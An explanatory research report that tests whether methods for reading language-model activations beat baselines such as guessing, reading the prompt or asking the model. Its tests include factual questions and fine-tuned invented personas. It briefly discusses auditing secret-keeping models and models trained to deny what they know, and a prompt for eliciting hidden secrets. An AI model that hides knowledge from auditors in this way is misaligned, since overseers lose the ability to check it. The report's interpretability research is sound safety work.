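# Does Reading a Language Model's Activations Beat Guessing, Reading the Prompt or Asking the Model?

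## What a reader of activations is compared with

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Between input and output, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Nobody can tell what these numbers mean by looking at them, so researchers have built methods that turn them into words, which may be likely next tokens, labels for concepts, or whole answers to a question such as "What is the secret word?" In this report, a reader is any such method, and the target is the model whose activations it takes in. Much of the interest in readers comes from AI safety, because an auditor with a good reader might find a harmful goal that a model had picked up in training, even if the model's replies gave no sign of it.

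Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a reader of activations works. A reader that is right 60% of the time may have given the most common answer every time, or it may have recovered the prompt from the activations and answered from that, which anyone with the prompt could do. Its accuracy is informative only when compared with that of a method that has no access to the activations.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer adds two terms to this vector. One is the output of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other is the output of a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu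 and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a channel through which all the components exchange information. Most readers of activations take their input from this stream, which holds one vector per token per layer. Because of attention, the vector at the last token of a prompt can contain information from any part of the prompt, along with what the lower layers have computed from it.

### How the readers work

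The logit lens is the simplest of these methods. A transformer multiplies the vector from its last layer by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens multiplies a vector from an earlier layer by the same matrix. The resulting ranking of tokens is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped computing at that layer. However, vectors from middle layers may not have the format the matrix requires. Barez and colleagues add that a token's presence in the ranking shows only that it can be recovered from the vector, and the model may not use it.

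A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the summed strengths of the directions, which keeps most of the strengths at zero. Many of the learned directions, or features, respond to one recognisable kind of text. A separate program then collects the passages that activate each feature most strongly and infers a label from them. A reading is a list of these labels. Because the labels are based on passages of text, the list can easily amount to a description of the prompt.

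Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used a language model as the translator, without training it for the purpose. They run the target on a source prompt and copy the vector at one token and one layer. Then they start a second run on a different prompt, designed to draw out the vector's content, and replace the vector of a placeholder token with the copy before letting the run finish. One such prompt is a string of repetitions, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", which the model tends to continue by naming whatever the vector at the question mark stands for. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions changed from layer to layer, from Great Britain to the Great Depression to the king. The logit lens is a special case of this method in which the vector goes straight into the last layer.

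The layers above the insertion point keep computing, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues concede that these layers can add information that the vector did not hold. However, nothing else from the source prompt can reach them. The paper also compared Patchscopes with probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict one property from activations. Patchscopes did significantly better on six of twelve factual and commonsense tasks. Both methods read activations, so the comparison cannot show that reading them was necessary. *SelfIE* (2024) similarly has a model explain its own hidden vectors by inserting a vector into a prompt that asks for an interpretation.

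A model's output can degrade when a vector from elsewhere is inserted into its computation, because it wasn't trained on such input. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) therefore trained the model that reads the activations. LatentQA is also their name for the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and they call the training method Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Each training example pairs activations from the target model with a question and its answer. In one example, the target model processes an instruction to evoke triumphant hubris in its next reply. The question is how the assistant will craft its responses, and the answer describes a tone of self-assured victory. An off-the-shelf language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers. Fine-tuning, or further training on these specialised examples, then teaches a second model to produce the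 answer from the question and the activations. LIT inserts the vectors of all the tokens at one layer, whereas Patchscopes inserts a single vector.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept this scheme and widened the training. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned language model whose prompt names the layer of origin, holds one placeholder token for each vector, and ends in a question in ordinary English. Near the bottom of the oracle's stack the method adds each target vector v to the placeholder's own vector h, after stretching or shrinking it to the same length:

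new h = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Three tasks make up the training set of about a million examples:

- **Questions about system prompts.** The data come from Pan and colleagues. The target has a standing instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. Its activations may come from the instruction itself, from the user's message alone, or from the message and the reply.
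- **Classification.** Seven existing datasets supply yes/no questions about a text, for instance whether a film review is positive.
- **Context prediction.** The oracle gets the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Any body of text will serve, so the supply of examples has no limit.

The researchers trained the oracle only on activations from the original model, then applied it unchanged to fine-tuned copies of that model. The context-prediction task matters for interpreting the results because it rewards the oracle for recovering surrounding text, and a reader that can do that can answer many questions from the recovered text (text inversion).

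Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong and were not trained to express uncertainty. The AI company Anthropic describes a subtler failure in its account of the method. A target may represent several facts about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to predict demographics could draw that conclusion itself, giving an answer that is true of the user but misdescribes the target. Natural language autoencoders are another kind of trained reader. They pair a model that describes an activation with one that rebuilds the activation from the description.

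### What activations could add to the text

The weights of a model are the numbers that training has set. Weights and text together fix the activations: run the same model on the same text again and the same vectors come out. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew the consequence for a single model whose weights stay as they are. Let S be a sentence, R the activations it produces, and T some property of the sentence, such as the part of speech of one of its words. Then

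I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

where I, the mutual information, measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The result follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem by which processing can lose information but never create it. Pimentel and colleagues went on to doubt whether looking for properties of a text in a model's activations is a well-grounded enterprise at all.

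That conclusion is too strong, because mutual information doesn't account for how much work it takes to extract an answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that accounts for the observer's computational limits. Processing the data can increase this quantity. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text but is useless without the key. A model's layers may similarly make the information in a prompt easier to extract.

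On a question about the text, activations can help only by saving work, and a capable enough reader of the text should be able to do as well without them. Questions about the target model are different, because its weights cannot be worked out from the text. For example, three copies of one model could each be fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it, then sent the same greeting. Someone who knew the three words but saw only the greeting would have to guess which word belonged to a given copy, and would be right one time in three. The activations would differ between the copies because the weights do. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test like this, with a reader trained on the original model and three fine-tuned versions of it. The same text gave three different readings. Text inversion cannot explain that,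 since it would have recovered the same text each time.

Anything activations reveal beyond the text therefore concerns the model's weights and the computation they perform on it. Even this information may be available without reading activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines information as privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. If the target model reveals a secret word when asked, that word is not privileged, even though it is stored in the weights.

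Barez and colleagues discuss a related but separate claim, the privileged access hypothesis, that under the right conditions a language model has an advantage over outsiders in interpreting itself. They cite two findings in its favour. Models sometimes reported a concept that researchers had injected into their activations, and trained readers usually work better when they start as a copy of the target. They also cite a study against it, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted that of other models. Starting from a copy also makes it harder to tell where an answer came from, because the copy already has the target's general knowledge in its own weights. If the prompt mentions the United States and the question is about the currency, either model could have supplied the correct answer, "dollar".

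### The baselines, weakest first

A baseline is a score obtained without some or all of the information the reader had. Each baseline the reader beats rules out a particular explanation of its score that doesn't depend on reading the activations.

| Baseline | What it has to go on | Explanation that a win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the answer distribution | The question and how often each answer occurs | A lopsided answer key |
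| The reader with no activations inserted | The question, in the reader's usual prompt | Facts and habits in the reader's own weights |
| A model given only the tokens under the activations | Those tokens, as text | The plain meaning of those words |
| A model given the whole prompt | All the text that the target processed | Recovery of the prompt, then ordinary reasoning |
| Asking the target | The target's reply to a direct question | Information that the target gives to anyone who asks |
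| The best black-box elicitation | Any prompts, any number of samples | Information that a cleverer question would have brought out |

Karvonen and colleagues compare their oracles with the same model before oracle training, and both receive the activations. This comparison measures how much the training contributes. To measure how much the activations contribute, an experimenter has to test the trained reader without activations or with activations from an unrelated text.

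Attention carries information from earlier text into later activations, so it matters whether the comparison model gets the whole prompt or only the tokens the activations came from. A reader given vectors from twenty tokens may beat a model given the same twenty tokens simply because an earlier sentence left a trace in the vectors. In the system-prompt questions, for example, the oracle gets vectors from the user's message alone, but attention has already carried the instruction to talk like a pirate into them. A model given only the message will do badly at guessing the instruction, while a model given the full prompt can copy it out. Beating the message-only model would be useful to an auditor who has no access to the system prompt, but it would give no information about the target's weights.

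A text-only baseline can also score lower merely because of how it phrases its answers. Li and colleagues follow earlier work in counting an answer as right if it appears within the first 20 generated tokens. A reader trained on short answers can easily meet that rule, but an ordinary chat model may spend its 20 tokens on a preamble. For some of their experiments, they therefore trained a text-only model on the same questions and answers as the reader, which makes the comparison fairer.

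Each baseline is stronger than the last only if the target model cooperates. If researchers have trained a model to deny what it knows about the user, asking it directly may be less accurate than guessing at random. Black-box elicitation covers everything else that someone can try without access to the model's internals. For the secret-keeping models on which Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles, the best earlier black-box method was to have the model complete the user's turn from an opening such as "The secret is". The strength of this baseline depends on the effort put into it and has no natural limit, so experimenters who tune the question they ask an activation reader should tune the elicitation prompt just as hard.

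Such controls date back at least to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which gave probes a second task with random labels. A probe could succeed at this task only through its own capacity to learn.

### Replacement tests and addition tests

Two different experiments go by the name of "comparison with text". A replacement test sets a method that has only activations against a method that has only text. An addition test gives both methods the text and gives one of them the activations as well. Hewitt and colleagues drew this distinction for probes. With B for the baseline input, R for the activations and Perf for a probe's performance, the two measures are

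replacement: Perf(R) − Perf(B)

addition: Perf(B and R together) − Perf(B and a blank)

where the blank is a vector of zeros that keeps the two inputs the same size.

Activations can add information even when a replacement test ends in a tie. Suppose a text-only model and an activation-only reader each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, so the measured difference is zero. If they get the same 70 right, the activations are probably redundant, unless some questions need a clue from each source. If they share only 50 correct answers, each gets 20 right that the other misses, and someone who saw both answers and always knew which to trust would score 90. The overlap could be as small as 40, in which case at least one of them is right on every question.

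Activations can score below a baseline on the replacement test and still add information to it. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that encodes part of speech only for words whose part of speech is ambiguous. Because most words are unambiguous, it would score below a baseline that looks each word up, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. Real models show a mild form of this. In the top layer of ELMo, an older language model, coarse part-of-speech information measured 0.16 bits on the replacement measure and 0.20 bits on the addition measure.

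Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether adding modern activation readers improves predictions of a target model's behaviour. A predictor model received the transcript of a conversation with the target and a claim that a certain edit to the prompt would change the target's behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. One version of the predictor had only this information. Other versions could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions.

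This result is stronger evidence against the tools on that task than a tie in a replacement test would have been, because the predictor had the text throughout. But it depends on the predictor. The tool outputs improved some of its answers and misled it on others, so a predictor that better judged when to trust them might have gained from them overall. A gain would not have proved that the tools had found privileged information, because activations can also help a weak text reader by saving it work. Repeating the test with a stronger text reader would show whether that explained the gain.

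### Three pieces of arithmetic

Raw accuracies from different tests are hard to compare because guessing pays better on some than on others. The usual correction expresses a score as a fraction of the room above the baseline:

corrected score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A hypothetical reader has 60% accuracy on questions with four possible answers. If the answers are equally common, guessing gets 25% and the reader's corrected score is 0.35/0.75, or 47%. If one answer is right half the time, always guessing that answer gets 50%, and the reader's corrected score falls to 0.10/0.50, or 20%.

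Some scoring rules allow several tries. If each try has a probability p of being right by luck, the tries are independent, and one success is enough, then k tries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 5, the formula gives a 41% chance of at least one correct guess. A reader that scores 45% under this rule therefore beats guessing by only 4 percentage points, rather than the 35 suggested by the 10% guess rate for a single try. In the evaluations that Li and colleagues reproduced, Patchscopes inserts a vector into every layer of the reader in turn, collects one output per layer, and gets credit if any of them contains the answer. They suspect that lucky guesses explain some of its better scores on questions with few possible answers, such as a person's favourite sport. The formula probably overstates the luck, because outputs that all derive from one vector will often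 repeat each other. Giving the reader the same number of tries with no activations inserted would directly measure how often it succeeds by guessing.

The last quantity is the surviving share, the part of a reader's lead over a weak baseline that remains over a stronger one:

surviving share = (reader − strong baseline) / (reader − weak baseline)

If the reader scores 60%, guessing (the weak baseline) 25% and a model with the whole prompt (the strong baseline) 50%, the reader's lead falls from 35 points over guessing to 10 over the model, so the surviving share is 29%. The share is zero when the strong baseline ties with the reader and negative when the baseline scores higher. It is also unstable when the original lead is small. With a reader at 30% and a weak baseline at 26%, a one-point change in the strong baseline's score moves the share by 25 percentage points.

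The surviving share depends on the test's design, just as the raw scores do. Suppose guessing scores 25%, text alone 70%, activations alone 70%, and the two together 75%. The replacement test compares activations alone with text alone, so the surviving share is zero. If the combined score is used instead of the activations-only score, the share is 5/50, or 10%.

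## Factual questions that the prompt already answers

Ghandeharioun et al. and Pan et al. both tested their readers on general knowledge questions, such as which currency a country uses. Li et al. repeated these tests and added a control that needs no activations. They gave the question and the text that the target had processed to an ordinary copy of the same model. The copy did as well as the better of the two readers.

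### How the test works

Each question comes from a fact with three parts: a subject, a relation and an object, such as United States, currency, dollar. The target processes a fragment of text that mentions the subject, for instance "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin,". The reader gets the prompt "The official currency of x" and the activations from this fragment, and should answer with the New Zealand dollar. The text-only model gets the same prompt and the fragment itself. To count as correct, an answer must contain the object in its first 20 tokens. The fragment doesn't name the currency, but it does name the country, so a model that has learned New Zealand's currency can answer from the text alone.

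Li and colleagues used two models with about eight billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 8B (Llama 3 from here on) and Ministral 8B. In the main experiment, the target and the reader start from the same model. For LIT, they trained the reader on activations from layer 15. They then inserted the vectors of all the fragment's tokens into the reader's first layer and collected one answer. Patchscopes uses a single token's vector and produces one output for each layer of the reader, which gives 32 outputs on Llama 3. It is scored as correct if any output is right. The scores for both methods are averages over activations from layers 1 to 15. An early trial with all of Llama 3's layers gave worse results.

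The questions favour a text-only model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues drew them from an existing collection of facts and kept a fact only if GPT-J, the older model they were studying, produced the object within 20 tokens of a prompt that stated the relation. This filter was reasonable, since nobody can expect to find a fact in a model that never learned it, but it also removed every fact that GPT-J could not supply from text alone. Li and colleagues reused the code that generates the questions, and Llama 3 will also be able to supply most of the facts that GPT-J could.

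### The scores

The table gives the percentage of right answers for each relation.

| Relation | Examples | Llama 3: LIT | Llama 3: Patchscopes | Llama 3: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 128 | 79 | 31 | 82 | 77 | 14 | 85 |
| Food's country of origin | 36 | 45 | 21 | 58 | 48 | 1 | 45 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 66 | 41 | 59 | 59 | 22 | 57 |
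| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 84 | 73 | 76 | 78 | 61 | 83 |
| Product's company | 864 | 67 | 32 | 67 | 67 | 47 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 176 | 41 | 28 | 43 | 39 | 15 | 67 |
| **Average of the six** | | **64** | **38** | **64** | **61** | **27** | **68** |

On Llama 3, LIT leads Patchscopes by 26 points but has no lead over text, so the surviving share is about zero. On Ministral, LIT scores below text, and the share is about −20%. Because Patchscopes is an earlier method of reading activations, these shares measure how much of LIT's advantage over that method remains, not how much of its advantage over chance. Most of the deficit on Ministral comes from the constellation questions. Without them, the averages are 66% for LIT and 68% for text.

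LIT scored higher than the text-only model on athletes' sports on Llama 3, with 84% against 76%, and on their positions, with 66% against 59%. Li and colleagues mark both differences as statistically significant. These two relations contain two-thirds of all the examples, but the averages weight 36 questions about food the same as 1,344 about positions. If every example counts once, LIT gets about 71% on Llama 3 and the text-only model 66%. On Ministral, LIT gets 66% and the text-only model 69%. The claim that neither reader beats the text-only model therefore depends, for Llama 3, on how one averages. The significance tests also need some care, because LIT's 13-point deficit on food is about five questions, which is too few to be significant unless the test counted answers from different layers as separate observations.

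One of the fragments reads "is the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow,". It doesn't mention sport, so a model asked which sport Eric Snow played has to recall that he was a basketball player. The activations may make this easier, because the target model has already started to retrieve information about him. A simpler explanation is that, under the 20-token rule, the wordier text-only model may have run out of tokens before it got to "basketball".

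The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. The text-only model that Li and colleagues trained on LIT's questions and answers shouldn't have been this wordy, but it got only 39% on sports. It was working from text that another model had reconstructed almost perfectly, and the untrained model got 76% from the same reconstructions, so the training evidently damaged something other than the length of the answers. LIT's lead on sports also disappears on Ministral, where the text-only model is ahead by five points, so the lead looks more like a peculiarity of one model than a general advantage of activations. Rerunning the text-only model with a limit of 100 tokens would take little compute and help show which explanation is right.

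The scoring of Patchscopes has the opposite bias, because it gets 32 chances where the other methods get one. The comparison in the original paper had a similar bias. Patchscopes outscored probes on six of twelve tasks, but the probes had to rank the right answer first, while Patchscopes was counted as correct if any of its outputs contained the answer. When Li and colleagues allowed it a single output, by moving vectors from layer 15 into the reader's first layer, its average on Llama 3 fell from 38% to about 10%. Having fewer chances for a lucky hit may not explain the whole drop, because the first layer may be a bad place to insert the vector.

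The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues reran the method with their released code, sequentially instead of in parallel on several processors, the average rose from 38% to 49%, and the score on sports rose from 73% to 86%. Even 49% is well below the text-only model's 64%, but small differences between Patchscopes and other methods are hard to trust when the way the runs are scheduled can change the average by 11 points.

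### Rebuilding the text from the activations

A tie in accuracy doesn't show how LIT gets its answers. Li and colleagues suspected text inversion, in which a reader reconstructs the target's input and answers from that. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* gives the same explanation for activation oracles. To test whether text inversion could account for the scores, Li and colleagues did the two steps separately.

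They ran 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a large public collection of text, through the target and recorded the activations at layer 15. They then trained a model, the inverter, to reproduce each passage from its activations. The inverter never saw the factual questions during training. They gave it activations from the question fragments, then passed the text it produced, along with the question, to an ordinary Llama 3 with no access to activations. If this two-step method can match LIT, recovering the input text from the activations is enough to explain LIT's score.

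Given the vectors of all tokens, the inverter recovered the fragments almost word for word. It scored 95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which an exact copy gets 100, and it got both names right in the fragment about the Snow family. Given the last token's vector alone, the best inverter, an older language model called T5-Base, scored only 13. It kept the structure and general subject but often got the names wrong. It turned the Snow family fragment into "is the sister of Michael Swan and Joe Swan", and a sentence about a team's move to Pizza Hut Park in 2005 into one about a move to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

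The next table compares the answers that Llama 3 gave from rebuilt text with those of the two readers, again in per cent.

| Method | Currency | Food | Position | Sport | Company | Constellation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All tokens* | | | | | | | |
| LIT, layer 15 only | 78 | 30 | 68 | 83 | 66 | 42 | 61 |
| Rebuilt text | 82 | 59 | 58 | 76 | 68 | 42 | 64 |
| *One token* | | | | | | | |
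| Patchscopes, any of 32 outputs | 31 | 21 | 41 | 73 | 32 | 28 | 38 |
| Patchscopes, one output from layer 15 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 16 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Rebuilt text (T5-Base) | 44 | 25 | 21 | 49 | 39 | 5 | 31 |

When the inverter has all the tokens, the rebuilt text gives the same average accuracy as the original, 64%. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Ministral, where the rebuilt text gave 68%, and with activations from layer 7 of Llama 3, where it again gave 64%. When each method is limited to one layer, LIT beats inversion by ten points on positions and seven on sports, the same two relations as before, and the two methods tie on constellations. Li and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that inversion always does better than the readers in this setting.

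With one token, the rebuilt text did better than Patchscopes on currencies and companies, about equally well on food, and much worse on athletes and stars. It probably failed there because it loses names. Someone who reads "Joe Swan" in place of "Eric Snow" can't tell which sport Snow played. Text inversion of this quality cannot account for Patchscopes' 73% on sports. However, the comparison counts Patchscopes as correct if any of 32 outputs is right and averages its score over fifteen source layers, while the rebuilt text comes from layer 15 alone and yields a single answer. With one output from layer 15, Patchscopes gets 16% on sports and the rebuilt text gets 49%.

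The one-token inverter was also far from the best possible. Li and colleagues stopped training T5-Base after two days, before it had converged. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) later developed inversion as a method in its own right. Its inverter reconstructs a text of up to 64 tokens from the last token's vector, without seeing any question. In a further stage of training, the inverter produces eight reconstructions of each text, which are ranked by how well another model can answer questions from them and how many names and numbers they preserve. The training then makes the inverter more likely to produce the higher-ranked reconstructions.

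On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the readers that answer questions directly scored 0.42 (an activation oracle), 0.47 (LIT) and 0.49 (a reader with a trained adapter). The inverter scored 0.46 after the first stage of training and 0.61 after four rounds of the second. On a larger target, with 24 billion parameters, inversion by a copy of the target also beat the best direct reader, 0.59 to 0.52.

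The improvement may be smaller than the scores suggest. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large as the 8B readers, answered the questions from the rebuilt text. It also judged the answers and supplied the scores for training, so the inverter may have learned to produce text that leads to high scores from one particular judge. Still, the first-stage inverter, which was trained without questions or a judge, already did about as well as the direct readers. In Zhao and colleagues' test on harmful requests, the direct readers scored between 0.54 and 0.66 at identifying what the user wanted, the improved inverter scored 0.77, and a model that could see the request scored 0.99.

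### What the tie can and cannot show

Text inversion could produce LIT's scores, but that doesn't prove that it does. LIT might sometimes find the currency already retrieved in the activations and sometimes only the country. In the New Zealand coin example, when asked for the official currency, LIT answered "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", a phrase from the fragment. When asked for the monetary unit, it correctly gave the New Zealand dollar. When the prompt asserted that the currency must be the shekel, its output agreed. This suggests that LIT had not found "dollar" in the activations, since its answer should then have been harder to change. But this is only one example, and the activations of a fragment about a coin can hold both the coin and the dollar.

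Li and colleagues argue that readers with privileged knowledge should have scored above the text-only model. That expectation seems wrong for this dataset, because the text-only model and the target are both Llama 3. A perfect reader would report exactly what Llama 3 has retrieved about New Zealand. It would be right whenever Llama 3 has retrieved the correct currency, and in those cases Llama 3 can also give the answer when asked. So a perfect reader would tie with the text-only model, apart from differences in phrasing. A reader that only rebuilt the fragment would also tie, because it too starts from Llama 3 and has the same facts in its weights. The score therefore can't distinguish honest reading from text inversion.

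The experiment therefore shows that this dataset is a poor test of readers. Its questions don't require information available only from the activations, because the target gives the answers when asked. A reader that used only the wording of the prompt could match LIT's 64%, and so could one able to reveal a hidden goal. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call readers a promising tool that needs better tests. They next taught the target facts about invented people that the reader could not know.

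The original experiments can be defended because they had a different purpose. Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted to know whether a single vector, cut off from its context, still contains enough information to recover a fact about its subject, and at which layers. They didn't need a text-only baseline for that, since nobody doubts that the fact can be recovered from the text. Li and colleagues accept that the questions can show whether processing has removed information about the input. This is useful to a researcher who studies how a model identifies the people and places in a sentence, but it doesn't help an auditor who already has the prompt and wants to find hidden information that the prompt doesn't contain.

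The experiment also tested activations only as a replacement for the text, so the tie leaves open whether someone with both would do better. The questions about athletes are the obvious place to check. Another limit is that the models are small and date from 2024. A larger model would know more athletes and constellations, which should raise both the text-only score and the reader's. But using a larger model would not fix the test, because a perfect reader of its activations would still tie with the model's own answers.

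### Readers from another model family

One way to separate the two sources of knowledge is to use a reader that isn't a copy of the target. If Ministral read Llama 3's activations and reported something that Llama 3 had learned and Ministral had not, the information could hardly have come from Ministral. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier moved vectors from a 7B model into a 13B model of the same family, which generally improved the descriptions of people and places. Li and colleagues used models from different families. For LIT they trained Ministral directly on Llama 3's activations, and for Patchscopes they fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's.

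With the change of model family, LIT's score fell from 79% to zero on currencies and from 84% to 20% on sports. Given a fragment about paella in the Balearic Islands, the reader placed the dish in Japan. Patchscopes, limited here to one output, scored low with either reader, so its results reveal little about the effect of the change. The LIT reader gave reasonable answers to questions like those in its training data, about how an assistant would express itself.

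Ministral gets 68% when it has the text, so a reader that could recover even the country from Llama 3's vectors should have done far better than zero on currencies. The reader had not learned to extract the plain content of the fragment, so its failure is not evidence for or against privileged information. Li and colleagues say that their training may have been inadequate and that they don't consider reading across families impossible.

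One model can read another's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), from some of the same researchers as the work on improved inversion, trains an adapter that converts a vector from the target model into a series of artificial tokens in the reader model's input format. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, this method scored 0.44 when Qwen3-4B read Llama 3.1 8B. That is below the 0.49 it scored when Llama read its own activations, but slightly above the score of the activation oracle, which was also built on Llama.

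The adapter first trains on 469,000 texts to help the reader reproduce the target's input from a single vector. It then trains on 950,000 questions about the content of the text. The method is therefore deliberately trained to invert text, and its results show that one model can recover the text given to another. Testing whether it can also recover knowledge stored in that other model would require questions that the two models would answer differently.

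## Invented people whose details are only in the model's weights

Li and colleagues built a test called PersonaQA by fine-tuning the target on biographies of invented people, so that only the target has learned the facts about them. The target then processes only "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the reader has to answer where this person comes from or what they like to eat. Recovering the prompt gives the reader only the name, so if its answer is right, it either got the fact from the target or guessed well.

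Each of the 72 people has a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts, and the target model is a Llama 3.1 8B trained on them. The readers were LIT and Patchscopes, as in the tests on factual questions, and neither was trained on the biographies. The text-only model, an ordinary copy of Llama 3, received the name and the question. An answer again had to appear within 20 tokens.

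The target gives these facts when asked, so they aren't privileged in Li and colleagues' sense. In one version of the dataset, it completed sentences such as "x is from" with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute, while a model without the fine-tuning got none right. The test is still useful because the experimenters know which facts fine-tuning put into the weights, so they can check whether a reader recovers any of them.

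### Three versions, each harder to guess

| Version | Example | What a guesser can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket | The name suggests a country, and the country suggests the rest |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes asado and skiing | Some answers are common whatever the name |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes Zephyrball | Nothing, for a reader that has never met these words |

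The next table gives the percentage of right answers on Llama 3.

| Version | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Text only | 36 | 13 | 0 | 9 | 22 | 11 |
| | Patchscopes | 17 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 40 | 42 |
| | LIT | 72 | 19 | 1 | 33 | 29 | 42 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| | Patchscopes | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 24 | 27 |
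| | LIT | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Fantasy | All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original version, LIT identifies the country 72% of the time and the text-only model 36%. LIT's score falls to 3% after shuffling, which leaves just as much information in the target's weights but makes the name useless as a clue. LIT's lead in the original version is therefore weak evidence that it reads information from the weights. The text-only model probably underestimated how well the country can be guessed from the name. Li and colleagues found that on Ministral, most of the text-only model's replies were refusals or chat that ran past the 20-token limit. On Ministral, LIT got 100% on countries and the text-only model 3%, but after shuffling both got 1%. The 97-point lead therefore came entirely from guessing by name and answering briefly.

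Patchscopes still gets about a quarter of the sports and board games right after shuffling. There are few popular sports and games, and Patchscopes has 32 tries at each question, so it can get some right by chance. Li and colleagues also gave the text-only model 32 tries, and it got 19% right in both categories. They attribute the remaining gap to its wordiness.

Another of their experiments is a better control because it changes only the facts the target was trained on. They took activations from the target trained on the original facts and scored each method's answers against the shuffled facts, which that target was never trained on. Patchscopes got 22% on sports and 27% on games. With the target trained on the shuffled facts, it got 24% and 27%, and it gained no more than two points on any attribute. LIT averaged about 4% with either target. So neither method shows any sign of having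 read the shuffled facts.

### Whose knowledge the reader reports

Li and colleagues also made the opposite swap. They gave the readers activations from the shuffled target, which had learned that Mohammad Aziz is French, and scored the answers against the original facts. LIT matched the original country 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time. It matched the original country less often, 72% of the time, when the target had learned the original countries. Patchscopes also matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones for sports (41% to 24%) and games (47% to 27%).

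The obvious explanation is that LIT recovers the name and infers a country from its own associations between names and countries. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* warns of the same confound in activation oracles. Alternatively, LIT may be reporting a real association in the target, though the wrong one for the question. The target learned before its fine-tuning that Aziz is a common surname in Pakistan, and its activations on "My name is Mohammad Aziz" may still encode that link alongside the newer fact. In either case, an auditor who took LIT's answer as what the target had learned about this person would almost always be wrong.

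The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. To answer "Zephyrball", a reader has to spell out a word it has never seen, using vectors from a sentence that doesn't contain it. It might fail even if it could recognise a familiar sport in the same vectors. Li and colleagues therefore trained the reader on the fantasy world before training it to read activations. They enlarged the dataset to 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They trained the target on all 200 people and the reader on 160, leaving 40 for testing.

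The taught reader now scored well above zero, but it did just as well with activations from an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on the fantasy world. The table gives averages over the six attributes, in per cent.

| Target | Patchscopes | LIT | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the invented facts | 35 | 24 | 25 |
| Has never seen them | 37 | 27 | not tested |

Li and colleagues conclude that the reader's answers come from its own knowledge when the target has none. This is true only in a weak sense, because the reader was probably guessing from a learned list of possible answers, such as Zephyrball for a sport, rather than recalling individual biographies. Recall would have given much better results. Before its LIT training, the reader could complete sentences about the sports of people it had been trained on with 97% accuracy, but LIT got only 26% on sports when reading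 activations from the ordinary Llama 3.

With ten equally common values, a single guess is right 10% of the time. LIT's averages are higher, but always giving the most common value would score 25% if a quarter of the people shared it. The actual score for that strategy would show whether LIT did more than guess. Patchscopes has more tries, and four independent guesses among ten equally common values would succeed 34% of the time, close to its 35%. The scores for single attributes are also noisy, since a score of 25% on 40 people has a standard error of about seven points. These caveats don't strengthen the case for the readers, because their scores didn't fall when the target's knowledge was removed.

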